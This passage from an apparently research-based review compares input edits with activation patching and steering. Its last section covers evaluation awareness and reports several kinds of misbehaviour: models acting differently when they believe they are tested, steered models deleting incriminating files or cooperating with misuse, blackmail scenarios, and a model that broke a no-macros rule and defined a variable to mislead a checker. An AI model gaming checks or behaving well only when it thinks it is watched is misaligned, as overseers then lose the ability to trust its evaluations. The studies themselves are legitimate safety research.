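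Trained networks gave larger structures (up to 365 elements) than the hand-built ones (at most 23). But untrained networks, which classified points no better than chance, gave structures of similar size, so a large structure is no evidence that the network has learned anything. For one quadrant, the structure had 220 elements in a trained network and 8, 370 and 419 in three untrained ones. A likely reason for the large structures is that the two input coordinates drive all seven or eight neurons, so moving the input tends to change several at once, whatever the weights are.

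Bleher tested the method only on these small networks. It would need changes to work on prompts, because a word can't be adjusted by a small amount.

### The price of staying natural

If two features are correlated, some combinations of their values are missing from the natural states. A researcher who wants to change one feature then has to either create a missing combination, which risks activating a hidden pathway, or let the other feature change too, in which case the intervention no longer isolates the effect of the first.

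In the artificial data with ten classes, both values of the first coordinate occur with all five values of the second, so patches could become more natural without losing isolation. Correlated features would make this harder.

The toy networks are at the other extreme, because h1 and h2 are equal in every natural state. Overwriting h2 alone gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), where the networks' outputs differ. The natural states with the same values of h2 are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and all three networks agree on both. Restricting interventions to natural states therefore avoids the misleading output of 5 in network C, but it also makes the networks impossible to tell apart by their outputs.

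A compromise doesn't help. Suppose a researcher sets h2 to 1 in the x = 0 run and lets h1 rise partway, to t. Network C then outputs

t + 5(1 − t) = 5 − 4t.

The hidden pathway contributes 5(1 − t), which reaches zero only at t = 1, when h1 has changed as much as h2. Moving the intervention closer to the natural state weakens the hidden pathway but also adds more of h1's effect.

Restricting interventions to natural states can also mislead. On natural inputs, h2 contributes nothing to the output of network C. Setting h2 from 1 to 0 by hand correctly shows no effect, but moving to the natural state with h2 = 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. That change comes entirely from h1, so attributing it to h2 would be wrong.

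### Choosing different units

In response, Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the right units for causal analysis are coordinates on the set of natural states, such as the position on the weekday loop, rather than arbitrary parts of the activation vector. The toy networks have only one such coordinate, x. On this view, an intervention loses nothing by moving h1 and h2 together, because the network never uses them separately. Wurgaft and colleagues also expect that fitting the coordinates to natural activations would help rule out maps flexible enough to align a network with any algorithm.

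An intervention that stays close to natural states can still change one variable in isolation if those states vary along more than one coordinate. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 25 unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned from this prompt which words could come next. The researchers fitted a surface to the average activations for the 25 squares. By steering along this surface, they could change the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical position, and vice versa. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

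This is a good answer for anyone who wants to control a model or explain its ordinary behaviour. But the researchers already knew the coordinates of the grid, and for most concepts nobody knows the coordinates. The prompts also affect which features seem inseparable. Two features that always occur together in one template may occur separately in another, so it is worth looking for prompts that separate them before overwriting either.

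When no input can separate two activations, as with h1 and h2, interventions restricted to states the network reaches leave some questions unanswered. For example, an engineer using only such interventions couldn't learn that deleting h2 would break network A but not B or C. The restriction would also have ruled out the Othello edits to boards that no game reaches, which showed that the model's procedure for finding legal moves extends beyond the positions in its training games.

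## Studies that used both kinds of experiment on one question

For the toy networks, a short formula explains every difference between the results of an input edit and a patch. Researchers have no such formula for a large model, but several have run both kinds of experiment on the same question. Their results are usually consistent once we account for which effect each experiment measured.

### A suggestion that the model rarely mentions

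Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied one such influence. They showed Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model descriptions of ethically complicated situations and asked whether each description's author was in the wrong. They treated community members' judgments as the correct answers. The edited prompts contained one additional sentence: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

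With this sentence, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. These figures may understate the suggestion's influence, because it pushes the model towards the correct answer whenever the author is in the wrong. Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113 of 500, based on a keyword search with manual checks.

Im and colleagues then looked for the activations that carry the influence. Sampled responses differ in wording, which makes their activations hard to compare, so the researchers fed the model the same response after each prompt. At every position, they compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when the sets are equal. An intervention's *recovery* is the share of the average divergence that it removes. Recovery is 100% for a perfect match and negative if the intervention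 increases the average divergence.

They patched activations at the closing question and at "filler" tokens in the response, such as line breaks, indentation and, for DeepSeek, punctuation. This recovered 16.2% for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Filler tokens alone accounted for 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone for 11.3% in DeepSeek. The patches recovered roughly 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

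The two results are compatible because the input edit measures the total effect of the suggestion, while the patch measures an indirect effect through a few tokens. Other tokens can carry the rest of the effect, including those of the suggestion itself, which later layers can still read in the run that contains it. But we can't conclude that the patched tokens cause 16.2% of Gemma's 3.6-point loss of accuracy, because recovery counts every word of the response, and most words don't decide the answer. Holding the response fixed also prevents the suggestion from changing an early sentence that then changes later ones.

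### Why matching activations recovered less

Im and colleagues trained a small network to choose which tokens to patch. It reads the activations at a middle layer and adds a correction to each. They trained one version to reproduce the activations from the run with the other prompt, and another to reproduce that run's output probabilities. The first version came closer to the activations but recovered less of the output. For DeepSeek, it recovered 20.4%, compared with 47.8% for the second version, and for Gemma its recovery was negative.

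Part of the reason is that squared error measures how large a mismatch is, not how much it affects the output. Suppose the correct change to two activations is (1, 10), and the later layers use only the first activation. A correction of (−0.5, 10) reduces the squared error from 1² + 10² = 101 to 1.5² = 2.25, a drop of almost 98%, but moves the output in the wrong direction. A correction of (1, 0) removes only 1% of the squared error but produces exactly the right output.

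Im and colleagues point to another reason, which is that the prompts differ. Later layers can attend to the suggestion in one run but not in the other. Even a perfect match at all the tokens the prompts share would therefore not fully block the suggestion's influence, and the outputs could still differ.

The comparison also favours the version trained on outputs. It was scored on the quantity it was trained to improve, and it could edit every token, whereas the other version edited only the question and the response. As with DAS, a correction trained on outputs may work through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Im and colleagues handled this well by using the trained network only to find candidate locations, then testing those locations by patching in activations from real runs. Recovery from these patches was much lower, and it is the better estimate of what these tokens normally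 carry.

### An image cue that has moved on

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, say in their subtitle that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". They used two datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the background (land or water) correlates with the type of bird. In UrbanCars, both the background and an accompanying object correlate with the type of car. They made matched images without the cue and kept only the pairs in which removing it lowered the predicted class's score by at least a minimum amount.

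They then ran the classifier on the original image and, in one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image. Their measure, *withdrawability*, is

W = [z(x) − z_l] / [z(x) − z(x′)],

where z is the logit of the class predicted for the original image x, x′ is the image without the cue, and z_l is the logit after the patch at layer l. This is the indirect effect through the cue's location divided by the total effect. If the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a patch that gives 5.3 has W = 0.9, and one that gives 7.7 has W = 0.1.

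A second measure, *locality*, shows how much of the difference between the two runs is at the cue's location. It is the length of the difference between the two runs' activation vectors at that location, divided by the sum of these lengths over all locations. Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when W falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. The table shows results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which represents an image as a set of tokens. Depth is 0 at the input and 1 at the output.

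| Dataset | Network | Locality fell before W | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Removing the cue from the image changes the prediction, but replacing the activations at the cue's location usually has little effect from about 60% of the way through the network. The subtitle is misleading because the cue was still in the image in the patched runs, and earlier layers had passed information about it to other locations before the patch. Patching every location in a late layer would have given a W of 1, because it would have replaced everything the later layers receive.

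The vision transformer also has a global token that collects information from the whole image, and Wang and Lu left it unpatched. In the standard design, the classifier uses only this token, so patching the image tokens after the last layer can't change the answer for any cue or image. Some loss of control is therefore built into the design. The experiment shows the depth at which it happens. Wang and Lu limit their formal conclusion to the cue's original location, and their data support that conclusion.

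The lock-in depth can help researchers choose where to correct the model's reliance on the cue. In 83.4% to 91.0% of cases, the best layer for this correction came before lock-in. Correcting at the best layer before lock-in gave 6.1 to 8.6 points higher accuracy on the worst-performing group of images than correcting at the best later layer.

### Names on CVs

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with language models deciding whom to interview. Every prompt contained an instruction against bias. With short prompts like those of earlier studies, four open-weight models chose Black and White candidates for interview at nearly the same rate. Adding a real company's name, its location and a description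 of its culture widened the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting one possible cause, the language about diversity in the company description (taken from Meta's careers page), left gaps of similar size. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the cause either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the name, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

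For the internal experiment, Karvonen and Marks ran the open-weight models on a separate set of artificial texts and took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and White people. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1 in every layer. They then changed each activation vector h to

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. They did this for race and gender at every token and every layer. The gaps fell to below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all.

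Here the two experiments agree. After the intervention, a CV has the same value along u whichever name is on it, so any remaining gap must come from information that doesn't pass through u. That gap is small, so most of the name's effect depends on these directions. Because the intervention acts on all layers, it doesn't show where the model uses them. The intervention doesn't seem to work by making the model insensitive in general, since the average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points, and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

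Setting the value along u to zero, a cruder intervention than moving it to the midpoint, worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is related to Gemma-3's unusually large activations. If the two groups average 40 and 44 along u, for example, moving a vector's value to the midpoint changes it by about 2, while setting it to zero changes it by about 42. Someone who had tried only zero might have concluded that Gemma-3 needs information about race to read a CV.

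The internal result also helps to interpret another input edit. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured members of the Black colleges' networks. On its own, this result is ambiguous because the colleges also differ in prestige and subject focus. But intervening on the race directions, which came from unrelated texts, removed most of this gap too. This is good evidence that the models treated the college as a sign of race, unless the directions also encode something like prestige.

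### Stories about false beliefs

In a false-belief test, a character believes something that the reader knows is false. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe the bag was full of chocolate.

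| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Four changes to another story, in which one person moves a cat while another is away, also produced wrong answers. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply.

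The edits also need care. Ullman first reported that making the bag transparent also changed GPT-3.5's completion of "She loves eating" to "chocolate". But that prompt had a double space before one of the sentences, and with a single space the completion was "popcorn".

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked inside models that can do a simpler version of the task. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They hypothesized that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks of the character and container together with the drink. When the question comes, the model finds the drink whose stored marks match the question, retrieves that drink's own mark ("second"),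 and uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues copied the activation vector at the last token of the prompt from a run on a source story into the run on the original story, whose answer was "coffee". The source story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. In layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the patch changed the answer to "beer". That is the first drink in the original story, so the patch must have copied the mark "first" and not a word. This is a strong test, since copying the source run's answer would have given "tea". After layer 56, the same patch did give "tea", because by then the model had fetched the word.

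Other stories added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other's actions. Patching that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model matches a marker stored at the sentence with a copy at the later tokens, and that changing only one of them breaks the match. Toy network A behaves similarly in the x = 0 run, where patching one hidden activation doesn't change the output but patching both does.

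GPT-3.5's errors suggest a shallow pattern and the patches suggest an orderly procedure, but the two studies tested different things. Prakash and colleagues chose models that rarely failed, and analysed 80 stories that their model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B got 95% of the stories without visibility sentences right, compared with about 1% for Llama-2-7b. The researchers also explained in their prompts that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and they stated explicitly in the visibility sentences who could see whom. In Ullman's stories, the model had to infer from the word "transparent" that Sam could see the popcorn.

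The models seem to have gone wrong at that inference. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. According to a review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications in the story resolves many of the errors. So a model could have a sound procedure for looking up beliefs and still answer wrongly because it has wrong information about who saw what. Running the patches on Ullman's stories in one model would test this.

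Newer models handle such changes much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the originals were in the training data. They tested models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, and found them consistently more robust to changes in the story or the prompt. They think reasoning helps the models find the right answer more reliably, and doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds.

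Some models also do well on harder tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and take actions to lead others to particular beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 25 points higher than humans', and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was not significantly different from humans'.

### Prompts and steering as shifts in one belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of experiment in every run. They asked each model whether it would say certain statements, some of which fit a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The prompt began with up to 128 examples of answers in that persona, and the researchers added a steering vector for the persona at one layer. Half the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a model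 couldn't match the persona just by preferring "Yes".

Their theory is that the model holds a degree of belief that it should act as the persona. Examples in the prompt are evidence for this belief, and steering changes how strong the belief is before any evidence. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N the number of examples and m the steering strength, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

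The left side is the log-odds of p, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises without limit as p approaches 100%. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to data. The exponent accounts for each further example adding less than the one before.

The formula makes three predictions. As N^(1−α) grows, p should follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It should do the same as m grows. Finally, the two effects should add up in log-odds, so the number of examples needed to bring p to 50% is

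N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, if a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 4² = 16 examples to reach p = 50% without steering (m = 0). It needs 2² = 4 with m = 1 and 6² = 36 with m = −1. Going from m = 0 to m = 1 raises p from 2% to 12% when there are no examples, and from 50% to 88% when there are 16. The prompt and the steering therefore seem to interact when measured in probability, but each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

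In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities across five personas. For N*, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation for N* in Qwen was lower, at 0.91. A 70-billion-parameter Llama needed far fewer examples, and the formula fitted it equally well.

The formula fails when steering is too strong. The probability then approaches 50%, even after many examples in the persona, so the model no longer distinguishes between the two answers. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to activations moving outside the region where the theory applies. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. The fit also describes averages over many prompts, not single answers.

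Within its range, the formula is useful for predicting when a long prompt will suddenly change a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that examples and steering change the same thing inside the model, because their effects would also add up in log-odds if each separately contributed a fixed amount to the final logits. Two other results suggest that the internal changes differ. Bigelow and colleagues found that the direction of the steering vector changed abruptly when they computed it from prompts with one example instead of none. Mishra and colleagues found that in a Llama model, adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, although the behaviour became more similar. Both methods might still change the same quantity computed in later layers. Researchers could test this directly by patching that quantity between a steered run and a run with examples.

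### Where the disagreements come from

Most of the apparent disagreements in these studies have one of four sources, and each calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Source | Example | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Ullman's stories and those of Prakash and colleagues | Run both experiments on the same prompts and model |
| Information that has spread | Late patches at an image cue's location | Patch more places, up to a complete cut |
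| Redundancy | GPT-2's backup heads | Change the suspected copies together |
| An unnatural state | Zeroing a direction in Gemma-3, or very strong steering | Try a smaller change or a replacement value from a real run |

Different prompts are the easiest source of disagreement to overlook, because researchers may describe both sets of prompts as the same task. The CV study found this disagreement even between two input edits, since changing the name had almost no effect in a short prompt but a large effect in a realistic one. An internal experiment on the short prompts would therefore have found hardly any bias to explain.

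A single patch can have little effect either because the information is spread, with a part in each of many places, or because it is redundant, with a full copy in each of several places. Widening the patch helps to distinguish the two. If the information is spread and the parts add up, the effect should grow gradually. If it is redundant, the effect should stay small until the patch covers nearly all the copies. In the suggestion study, patching only a fraction of the tokens had a measurable effect, which fits spread better. None of the five cases is a clear example of redundancy.

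The visibility result comes closest, because neither patch worked alone. A researcher could test the explanation that two markers have to match by starting from the story in which one character *can* see the other and patching in the opposite direction. Changing either marker alone should then be enough to lose the answer. If it still took both patches, the two places would be redundant, with either one enough to keep the answer.

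Sometimes two internal experiments disagree, and more than one source is involved. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe could read the answer supported by the prompt from the activations with at least 96.9% accuracy, but the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. To find out whether Qwen2.5-7B uses this information, Ding and Zhang intervened at layer 27:

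- Erasing one direction removed 96% of the difference in next-token probabilities between commonsense questions and their reversed versions.
- Shifting the activations along that direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.
- Replacing the whole activation vector at the last token with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers.

The two results are compatible, even though the first seems to show that the direction matters a great deal and the second that it hardly matters. Ding and Zhang computed the direction from the differences between commonsense questions and their reversed versions, so erasing it should make such pairs more alike, whether or not it decides the answer when the prompt contradicts common sense.

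The third result is also less informative than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so at layer 27 all or nearly all the information that determines the answer passes through the last token's vector. Replacing that vector mostly copies over the other question's answer, and gives little evidence about whether the model had worked out the right answer to the original question. Patching at an earlier layer, between two fictional worlds that support opposite answers, would better test whether the information the probe reads reaches the output.

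## What each kind of evidence supports about AI cognition

AI companies test language models by giving them opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence of their own wrongdoing. If a model leaves the evidence alone but remarks that the scenario looks like a test, its developers need to know whether it would also leave the evidence alone in a situation it took to be real. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it treats its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. Researchers have studied evaluation awareness with both input edits and internal interventions.

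"The model thinks this is a test" can mean at least four things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on a cue | Signs of a test change the answer | Input edits |
| An internal state carries information about the cue | Some activations differ between tests and real use | Readings of activations on many prompts |
| The network uses that state | The difference in those activations affects the answer in ordinary runs | Internal interventions, checked against ordinary runs |
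| The state works as a belief or intention | It responds to evidence, can be wrong and guides many kinds of behaviour | Both kinds of experiment, with many cues and tasks |

The first claim already implies that something inside the network carries information about the cue, since the prompt can affect the output only through the network. It doesn't establish which activations carry that information, or whether they represent anything as general as "this is a test".

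### Signs of a test in the prompt

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out the conditions an intervention must meet to show that X causes Y. The intervention must change X and stop X's usual causes from affecting X. Any effect it has on Y must go through X. It must also be unrelated to anything that affects Y by another route.

An input edit meets these conditions if X is a sentence in the prompt, because the researcher decides whether to include it and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If X is "the prompt looks like a test", the requirement to affect Y only through X is much harder to meet, because an edit that makes a test look like real use may also change the stakes or the instructions.

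Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to reveal when it believes it is being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests and the sign from the model's written reasoning.

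The researchers then told the model that it was an X100. In some runs they added that the conversation was an evaluation, that it was deployment (ordinary use), or that it was not an evaluation. They also steered the model with the difference between activations on evaluation and deployment prompts. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the sign.

| Prompts | X100 only | Told "evaluation" | Told "deployment" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
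|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Wording usually had more effect than steering. Telling the model it was being evaluated produced more signs than steering did on 12 of 14 datasets, and telling it that it wasn't being evaluated produced fewer signs than steering did on 10. The exception was the word "deployment", which lowered the rate of these signs less than steering did on all 14. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a conversation can be both deployment and an evaluation, so the model may have given more weight to the test-like features of the prompt.

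These results show that the sign depends on what the prompt states about evaluation, but they are weaker evidence about how the model recognises a test. A model that has learned "add § in evaluations" can follow the statement "this is an evaluation" without detecting from other cues that it is being tested. The comparison of sizes also depends on the steering strength, which the researchers limited to 10% or 12% of the activations' length per layer to preserve performance.

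The sign is least useful in scenarios where the model acts as an agent and has a chance to misbehave, which are the ones safety researchers most need it for. In these scenarios, the model added the sign in only 0.4% of responses, even when told that it was in an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the low rate to the scenarios' format, which was very different from that of the training prompts.

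Other edits make a test look more like real use instead of stating what it is. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in several open-weight models depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to think about its own thinking, eliminated the awareness. This edit shows why Woodward's third condition matters, because a model without such instructions may also reflect less on whether an action is right, and a change in its conduct might not come from the change in awareness.

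Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, combined editing with steering. They took 200 prompts that six small models confidently classified as tests and had another model rewrite the prompts to remove typical test features, such as multiple-choice formatting. On average, rewriting changed the classification to deployment in 48.2% of cases, steering in 27.0%, and both together in 70.5%.

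If the two methods succeeded independently, we would expect them to succeed together about 62% of the time, or 1 − (1 − 0.482)(1 − 0.270). The higher observed rate makes sense if each method pushes the same score part of the way towards a threshold, so that some prompts cross it only when both are used. But the study measured how the models classified the prompts, not how they behaved, and a model could classify a prompt as a test and still give the same answer as it would to a real user.

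### Reading awareness from activations

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for the claim that part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first criterion.

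Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer in each of six models, the probe ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real conversation over 70% of the time. Randomly chosen directions did not separate them in this way. But test prompts also differ from real conversations in style and subject, so the probe may have picked up one of those differences instead.

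The probe's score was also a poor predictor of when a model would mention being tested. Across prompts, its correlation with a judge's rating of the model's text stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it never exceeded the highest correlation for a random direction. Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the probe's direction, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Mentions were very rare without steering, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

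Donnelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Steering with one direction raised the rate of signs on harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%. But just before the model began its reasoning, the same direction predicted which ordinary responses would contain the sign no better than chance (a median score of 0.485, where chance is 0.5). Other methods of reading the activations did better at this position, with median scores of up to 0.717, but none was reliable on all four datasets.

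A direction that changes a behaviour need not track that behaviour in ordinary runs. Steering along it may start a process that usually begins elsewhere, or act through a pathway that ordinary prompts barely use. The mismatch could also arise because the researchers fitted their methods for reading activations to the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, which may store the information differently.

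A common objection to Harding's first criterion is that information is too easy to find, because a flexible probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers had this worry about Othello-GPT. Simple probes and comparisons with random directions help, but they don't show that the network uses the information, so Harding adds the second criterion.

A model's written output isn't a good substitute for examining its internals. Donnelly and colleagues cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models. Asking could prompt a model to look for signs of a test, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 had already recognised one.

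Developers now use tools that describe activations in words to look for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't mention it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports signs of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly without any mention of it. The tool found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company. This difference makes it less likely that the tool reports test awareness regardless of context, although the real tasks also involved lower stakes.

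Such a reading can easily turn into a claim about intention, as one case from training shows. The model had instructions not to use macros, used them anyway, and defined an unused variable called No_macro_used with the value True. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a trick to mislead a checker. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether this internal content affected the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such readings are only suggestive evidence for causal claims.

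### Suppressing awareness by steering

Researchers have steered models away from internal awareness to test whether it affects behavior. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments with 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

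| Test | Mentioned evaluation, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, all 14 vectors made the model mention evaluation less often. Most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced mentions of evaluation less and produced no misaligned actions.

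Anthropic also steered the model during simulated conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. Steering with several of the vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those from steering with random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

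The results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic used three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, it used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to these concepts, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. It had little effect on deception, for which no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

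### Did less awareness cause the worse behaviour?

Behaviour worsened when researchers used steering to suppress awareness. This shows that awareness caused the good behaviour only if the steering affected behaviour through awareness alone, which is Woodward's third condition.

Another possible explanation is that any sufficiently strong disturbance makes a model behave worse. The random features are evidence against this for Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic scaled them to match the chosen features, not the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. Also, a model that misbehaves on none of 100 prompts could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. One or two misaligned actions are therefore weak evidence that a vector had an effect. A rate of 8% or 9% is much stronger evidence, even though it is the highest of 14 results.

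A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to a news summary by gentic.news, unrelated vectors, including one about placing things on a shelf, changed the blackmail rate as much as the awareness vectors did. If so, the GLM-5 result can't support a conclusion about awareness. This doesn't refute the Sonnet 4.5 result, but it shows that researchers need to test a range of controls on each model.

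Steering might also impair something more specific, such as careful reasoning. In one scenario, unsteered Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files, but the steered model deleted them without discussing the ethics. Anthropic considers that omission unusual for misaligned actions on these prompts and suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may simply have degraded its reasoning.

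Degraded reasoning explains another transcript less well. The steered model wrote that a policy prohibited using certain data, then used the data to improve its results, so it had evidently understood the rule. But steering could weaken a separate ability, that of giving a rule enough weight, without affecting the model's view of whether the situation was real.

A vector may also combine awareness of being tested with something else that affects behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the feature labels don't refer to ethics. That is some reassurance, but given a label such as "fake or suspicious content", suppressing suspicion could make a model less wary of a dubious request even if the model never considered whether the request was a test. This would fit the finding that steered models mostly became more compliant.

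Even if awareness of being tested is responsible for a change in a model's behavior, recognizing the test may matter less than writing about it. A model that has written "this appears to be a test of my honesty" may then answer honestly because an honest answer fits what it has written. Researchers can check this by editing the written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

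One objection to Woodward's conditions themselves is that awareness, if a network has it, consists of activations, so nobody can change the awareness without changing activations that may have other effects. Woodward later relaxed the conditions to allow for changes that necessarily accompany the intended one. That helps only if we know which activations make up the awareness and which merely accompany it, and the steering experiments were supposed to help find this out. Steering also doesn't fully control the state, because the activations it shifts still depend on the prompt.

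Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) suggests a further check. Craver counts a part as a component of a mechanism if experiments show that changing the part changes what the whole does, and that changing what the whole does changes the part. For a network, this means intervening on a state to see whether behaviour changes, and giving the network different inputs to see whether the state changes.

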